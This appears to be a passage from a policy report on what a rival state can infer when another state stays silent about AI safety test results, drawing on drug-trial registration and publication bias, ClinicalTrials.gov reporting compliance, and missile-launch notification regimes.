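Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, modelled drug companies and found that a compulsory register of trials, combined with voluntary publication of results, can produce full transparency. This system closely resembles a published test plan, since companies need not promise to publish their failures. But companies also gain less from trials under it and so have less reason to run them, which supports the concern that openness discourages testing.

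Jagadeesan and Viviano (2024) make a similar argument about journals in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*. If experiments with published plans are expensive enough, a journal does better to accept cheaper studies as well, even though researchers may have manipulated some of them. A journal that accepted only the experiments would get too little research.

The loss to B could be large. Without published plans and with q = 0.75, A publishes passes on 60 of the 80 safe models. If a duty to publish plans led A to drop the test for half of its models, then at c = 0.95 B would see passes on only 38. B would learn more from each silence, but A would have tested fewer models.

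### Why the theories disagree

The models differ mainly in what the sender can do and what the reader can see.

| Work | Can the sender always get evidence? | What the reader sees of the testing | What follows for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dye | No | Nothing | Partly telling, depending on q |
| Kasy and Spiess | No | A message sent before the data arrive | Reader can assume the worst about planned results |
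| Lou | Yes, at no cost | Only what the sender shows | Essentially everything comes out |
| Escudé | Yes, at no cost | Only what the sender shows | A full confession, but the sender learns little |
| Whitmeyer and Zhang, secret testing | Yes, at a cost | Only what the sender shows | Telling, if testing is cheap |
| Whitmeyer and Zhang, open testing | Yes, at a cost | All of it | Innocent, because the sender chose not to test |

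Which of these fits a state depends on the test. Written questions about pathogens cost almost nothing to run, as tests do in Escudé's and Lou's models. B could reasonably put q at 0.95 without any plan, so a plan with a completion rate of 0.95 would add nothing. A could also easily run such a test in secret before deciding whether to list it.

A trial with novices is much closer to Dye's setting, since many states will never have run one. If B puts q at 0.3, silence raises its estimate of failure only from 20% to 26%. If A had published a plan with c = 0.95, silence past the reporting date would raise the estimate to 83%. The trial is also hard to run once in secret and again under the plan, because the secret run would need its own volunteers and laboratory. If there were only a 5% chance that A had already run it in secret, leaving it out of the plan would have a weight of 1.2, and B could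 treat the omission as only weak evidence of failure.

Published plans would therefore help most with slow and expensive tests, which a burdensome duty to publish plans is most likely to discourage. B could reduce that risk by asking for very little, such as a plan for a single trial on a named model that gives the start date, the reporting date and which score A will publish.

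## What happened where tests had to be announced in advance?

For years, drug companies and nuclear powers have had to announce many of their tests in advance. Their records show how much a reader can learn from silence once a list of tests exists, and who gets to see the list.

### Antidepressant trials that only the regulator could count

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the plan for each trial to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the trial starts. To win approval, it must later give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, good or bad. The FDA therefore knows which trials the company has run. For decades, though, doctors mostly knew only what medical journals printed.

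In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), a team led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published reports. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, three were published as negative or questionable, 11 were published in a form that the team thought made them look positive, and 22 weren't published. A doctor who read every published report would have counted 48 of 51 trials as positive, or 94%, while the FDA's figure was 51%.

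Of the 36 negative trials, 22 went unpublished, compared with one of the 38 positive trials, so silence was about 23 times as likely after a negative trial. A reader who had the FDA's list of trials but not its verdicts would have raised their estimate that a trial was negative from 49% to 96% on finding that nobody had published it. Without the list, a doctor couldn't have noticed that a report was missing.

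The list alone wouldn't have exposed the 11 negative trials that looked positive in print, which made up 23% of the apparent successes. Readers also needed to know what each trial had set out to measure, which the FDA could see in the plans.

*Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that 32 never had an article of their own. Of these, 23 appeared only in papers that combined several trials, and nine appeared nowhere. The combined papers gave the individual result on the original question for only 22% of those 23. State A could likewise report a failed biological test only as part of an average safety score, and B would have to decide whether that counted as a report.

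The 2008 study did not establish whether companies had withheld results or journals had rejected them, but the effect of the missing results is the same either way.

### What changed after registration became normal

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register run by the US government, opened in 2000. In 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it in advance. A 2007 federal law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for the register to include results.

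In a follow-up to the first study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published all 15 positive trials. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were reported as negative, six went unpublished and two appeared only in a combined paper with a positive conclusion. The share of negative trials reported as negative had risen from 11% to 47%. The published results still overstated how well the drugs worked, but by about half as much as before.

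The paper also lists each trial's public register number, if it had one. Sorting the trials by that number gives a sharper contrast than the comparison over time.

| | Trials | Negative trials | Negative, published as negative | Negative, published as positive | Negative, unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a register number | 22 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| No register number | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

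Every trial with a register number reached a journal in some form, and the six unpublished trials had no number. This doesn't establish that registration forced the results out. Five of the six unpublished trials tested a single drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits could account for most of the pattern. The journals' rule also gave companies a reason to register the trials they hoped to publish, but no similar reason to register the others. And a register number doesn't show that the company registered the trial before it knew the result.

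The improvement over time has other possible causes. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major role, but that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have brought about much of the change anyway. The newer trials were also about three times as large, with a median of 440 patients compared with 148, and large trials may be harder to leave unpublished.

### Did registration make the good news disappear?

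*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares heart medicine trials published before and after 2000. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only two did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance but none of the earlier ones.

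Most of the institute's large trials are published, so this comparison, unlike the antidepressant studies, isn't mainly about unpublished trials. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that earlier researchers measured several things and then presented whichever came out best as the main result. Registering a main measure in advance makes that difficult. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related measure showed a significant benefit. If researchers had been free to promote those results, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported success, almost exactly the earlier rate of 57%.

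The match is suggestive, and chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 17 in 30 to two in 25, but this doesn't show that registration caused the drop. Registration began for every trial at once, so anything else that changed around 2000 fits the data equally well. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of its large trials, whereas outside researchers had designed most of the earlier ones.

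Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For example, the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so their comparisons weren't tougher. But they say their design can't support a causal claim.

*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found, by contrast, that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the new drug at least as often as unregistered ones. One explanation the paper offers is that companies registered trials early when they expected them to go well. State A would be doing much the same if it listed only the tests it expected its model to pass.

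### A line in a register or a full plan

A register entry can contain very little detail. Economists also register their experiments, and some add an analysis plan that sets out how they will process the data. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and their colleagues used this difference to separate the effect of registration from the effect of an analysis plan. They collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021.

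Researchers looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one crosses the conventional line for statistical significance. If this is common, too many published results fall just past the line. Registered studies had about the same pattern as unregistered ones, but studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

According to the published version of the paper, many registrations have no analysis plan, or too little detail to limit what researchers do once they have the data. This fits the heart trials, where registration did commit researchers to a specific main measure.

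The economists' comparison also has a weakness, since researchers chose whether to write a full plan. Careful researchers may both write better plans and be less inclined to p-hack, so the difference may come from the researchers rather than their plans. Even so, the result gives B a reason to ask for the details of a test before giving weight to its title.

### Reports that never arrive

The register has been least successful at getting results posted on time. US law generally gives sponsors, the companies or universities responsible for a trial, one year after completion to post results. According to *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), sponsors posted results on time for only 13.4% of 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and were probably covered by the law.

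The latest official figure is from the FDA (2026), which reported in April 2026 that 29.6% of the trials that very likely fall under the law and are past their deadline had no results on the register. This figure counts only missing results, not late ones, so it can't be compared with the 13.4% to measure progress. *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, which Tidmarsh wrote when he directed the FDA's drug centre, reported that compliance had improved after stricter rules took effect in 2017, though many trials still fell short.

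How much B should infer from a missing report depends on why A didn't publish it. Suppose A's record matched the FDA's figure, with no report for 29.6 of every 100 announced tests, and 20 of the 100 models failed. If A lost reports regardless of the result, 20% of the models with no report would have failed, and B would learn nothing from a missing report. If A hid every failure, all 20 failures would be among the 29.6 missing reports, and B should estimate a 68% chance that a model with no report had failed.

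In a press release, the FDA said that companies often fail to disclose negative results, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused them of suppressing unfavourable ones. But the published analysis counts missing results without comparing them with those that were reported. Tidmarsh gives a more innocent reason for some of the gap. Large companies are better at reporting results than university hospitals, probably because they have departments that file them.

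A government that tests AI models could easily resemble the university hospital. If a small institute missed a deadline, B would need to know whether the institute had anyone whose job was to publish.

When most results are reported late, a missed deadline is very weak evidence of failure. *Towards monitoring of global health research* found that, of 200 global-health trials, 14.5% had reported results somewhere within a year of finishing and 58% within four years. If A published clean results at that pace and hid every failure, silence after one year would raise B's estimate of failure only from 20% to 23%. After four years the estimate would reach 37%, but by then A would have replaced the model.

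Trial results are posted slowly even for drugs that reach the market. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* found that, for the clinical trials behind new approvals, the average wait for posted results was 841 days in 2016 and 1,226 days in 2020.

Sponsors have also found ways to avoid a visible breach. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some left finished trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely to avoid disclosing the results. Others register late. In the global-health sample, researchers registered only 37% of trials before they began, and registered 38% of them over 60 days after the start. By then, some researchers could have had an idea of how their trial was going.

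*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the register held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024 and that the legal duty does not apply to most of them. The exempt studies include first-phase drug trials, which look mainly at safety. A missing result for an exempt study breaks no rule, so a reader has to check which rules apply before treating it as suspicious.

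Some results are missing from the register but available elsewhere. Researchers had published 65% of the global-health trials in journals but posted results for only 15% in a register. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* reports that in 2021 the FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance to Acceleron Pharma, over a cancer trial whose results had been published behind a paywall in 2019. An analyst who read only the register would have wrongly concluded that the company had stayed silent about the results.

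Enforcement has been light. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but TechTarget reported in April that the FDA had never collected one. The FDA's noncompliance letters do seem to work. Ocugen, which had not posted results from a trial of an eye drug that missed its main goals, submitted them within the 30 days the FDA gave it in 2022. The FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). But the agency has sent few of these letters, and no rival state has the authority to send one to A.

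### Missile launches and the data from them

The United States and Russia handled the announcement of a missile test separately from the data it produced. Under New START, the last treaty to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, each had to notify the other of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The treaty relied on a 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow, which requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should come down.

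New START had a separate rule for flight data. A missile under test radios measurements, known as telemetry, to the ground, and engineers use them to work out how it performed. Article IX provided for an exchange of telemetry "on a parity basis". The treaty's protocol required the two sides to exchange it for an equal number of launches, up to five a year, and each side chose which of its own launches to include.

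The earlier START treaty of 1991 had gone much further. It required both countries, with few exceptions, to broadcast telemetry from every test flight unencrypted and hand over the recordings, which helped each check the other's compliance with limits on what a missile could carry. New START's limits didn't depend on telemetry, so its telemetry exchange served mainly as a gesture of openness.

Under New START, each side knew about nearly all of the other's launches but received data only from those the other chose. Suppose A similarly announces ten safety tests to B, each with a 20% chance of failure, and may report only five results. A would normally have five passes to report. B would expect about two failures among the five missing results, so it should put the chance of failure on each at about 40%. If A could report as many results as it liked, it would publish every pass, and any missing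 result would be a failure. The limit gives A a legitimate reason to withhold some passes, so B cannot tell which missing results are failures.

The two governments hardly needed to guess from missing telemetry whether a missile had failed, because satellites and radar usually show whether a test flight went wrong. The launching country also had reason to guard telemetry from successful flights, because it reveals how the missile works.

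Launch announcements also outlasted the exchange of telemetry when relations worsened. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States stopped supplying telemetry that June. Both governments said they would go on announcing launches under the 1988 agreement. New START expired on 5 February 2026, after President Trump had passed up a Russian offer to keep to its limits for another year and called for a new treaty instead. The duty to exchange telemetry ended with New START, but the 1988 agreement is separate and did not lapse.

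Launch notices probably lasted longer because they protect the country that sends them, whose missile might otherwise look like the start of an attack. Unannounced AI evaluations don't cause that alarm, so A would have no similar reason to keep announcing its tests once relations with B worsened.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extends launch notices to a much larger group of more than 140 states. They agree to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets beforehand, giving the general class of vehicle, the planned launch window, the launch area and the direction. They also agree to declare their missile policies each year, including how many missiles they launched the year before. The code is a political commitment, with no inspectors and no provision for reporting test results.

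Compliance has been uneven even among the states that care most about missiles. The United States did not send launch notices under the code in its early years, and Russia stopped sending them in 2008, complaining that the United States wasn't doing its part. In 2010 the United States promised to begin sending notices. China, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan have never joined.

China's absence matters most for a comparison with AI, because China and the United States also have no standing agreement like the 1988 one. In September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice, but the Japanese government said it had received none. China could therefore choose whom to tell and how much, as could a state that announced its AI tests only as a courtesy.

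Missing notices under the code have been fairly easy to interpret because a state that tracks launches with its own sensors can compare them with the notices it received. It can work out how often another state launches without giving notice, and use that rate to judge what the next missing notice means. B could do the same with A's test plans only if it had some independent record of A's tests.

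### What can a rival see without being told?

The table compares four kinds of test by how hard they are to run in secret. The last two rows, the trial with novices and the set of written questions, are the AI tests discussed throughout this report.

| Test | Who outside the testing team has to know beforehand | What a rival might see if nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile launch | Usually pilots and ships near the flight path | The launch, the flight path and often a failure |
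| Drug trial | Ethics committee, patients, usually a regulator | Recruitment of patients and any register entry |
| Trial of novices using an AI model | Ethics reviewers, volunteers, a laboratory | Perhaps advertisements for volunteers |
| Written questions put to a model | Nobody | Nothing |

Advance notice is most reliable in the first row, where a rival could most easily find out about a test without it. Drug trials are in between. A company can leave a trial off a public register, as the antidepressant data suggest, but it can't treat hundreds of patients without leaving hospital records that investigators can search.

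If a developer leaves a set of written questions out of its plan, outsiders have nothing to compare the plan with. A register would therefore work better for trials with novices.

### Could AI tests have a register too?

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, which now apply to AI developers, call for risk summaries or safety reports when a company releases a model. Neither calls for an entry in a public register before each test begins. Britain's advance notice about Kimi K3 was the sort of entry such a register would hold.

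Copying ClinicalTrials.gov would require a way to enforce registration as well as a website. Registration in medicine grew quickly once the journal editors had made it a condition of publication, and Turner and colleagues cite a 73% rise over five months of 2005. AI companies and governments publish findings on their own websites, so no editor can reject findings from an unregistered test.

B could do part of the editor's job, without bluffing, by giving less credit to unlisted tests. A pass on an unlisted test is weaker evidence when A may have picked it from several runs. Listing a test in advance with a fixed number of runs would remove that doubt, if B had some reason to believe that A hadn't rehearsed it first.

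Turner's team could check the journals only because a regulator had the full results and later made its files public. The EU's AI Office will hold detailed safety reports that the public can't read. If it released them after a few years, outsiders could compare what companies had found with what they had announced, and estimate how often companies had stayed silent about a bad result.

The FDA sees a trial plan before the first patient enrols, so a company can't leave a bad trial out of the record afterwards. Under the EU code, by contrast, the AI Office receives a report that the developer writes after testing, so any test the developer leaves out would also be missing from the office's files.
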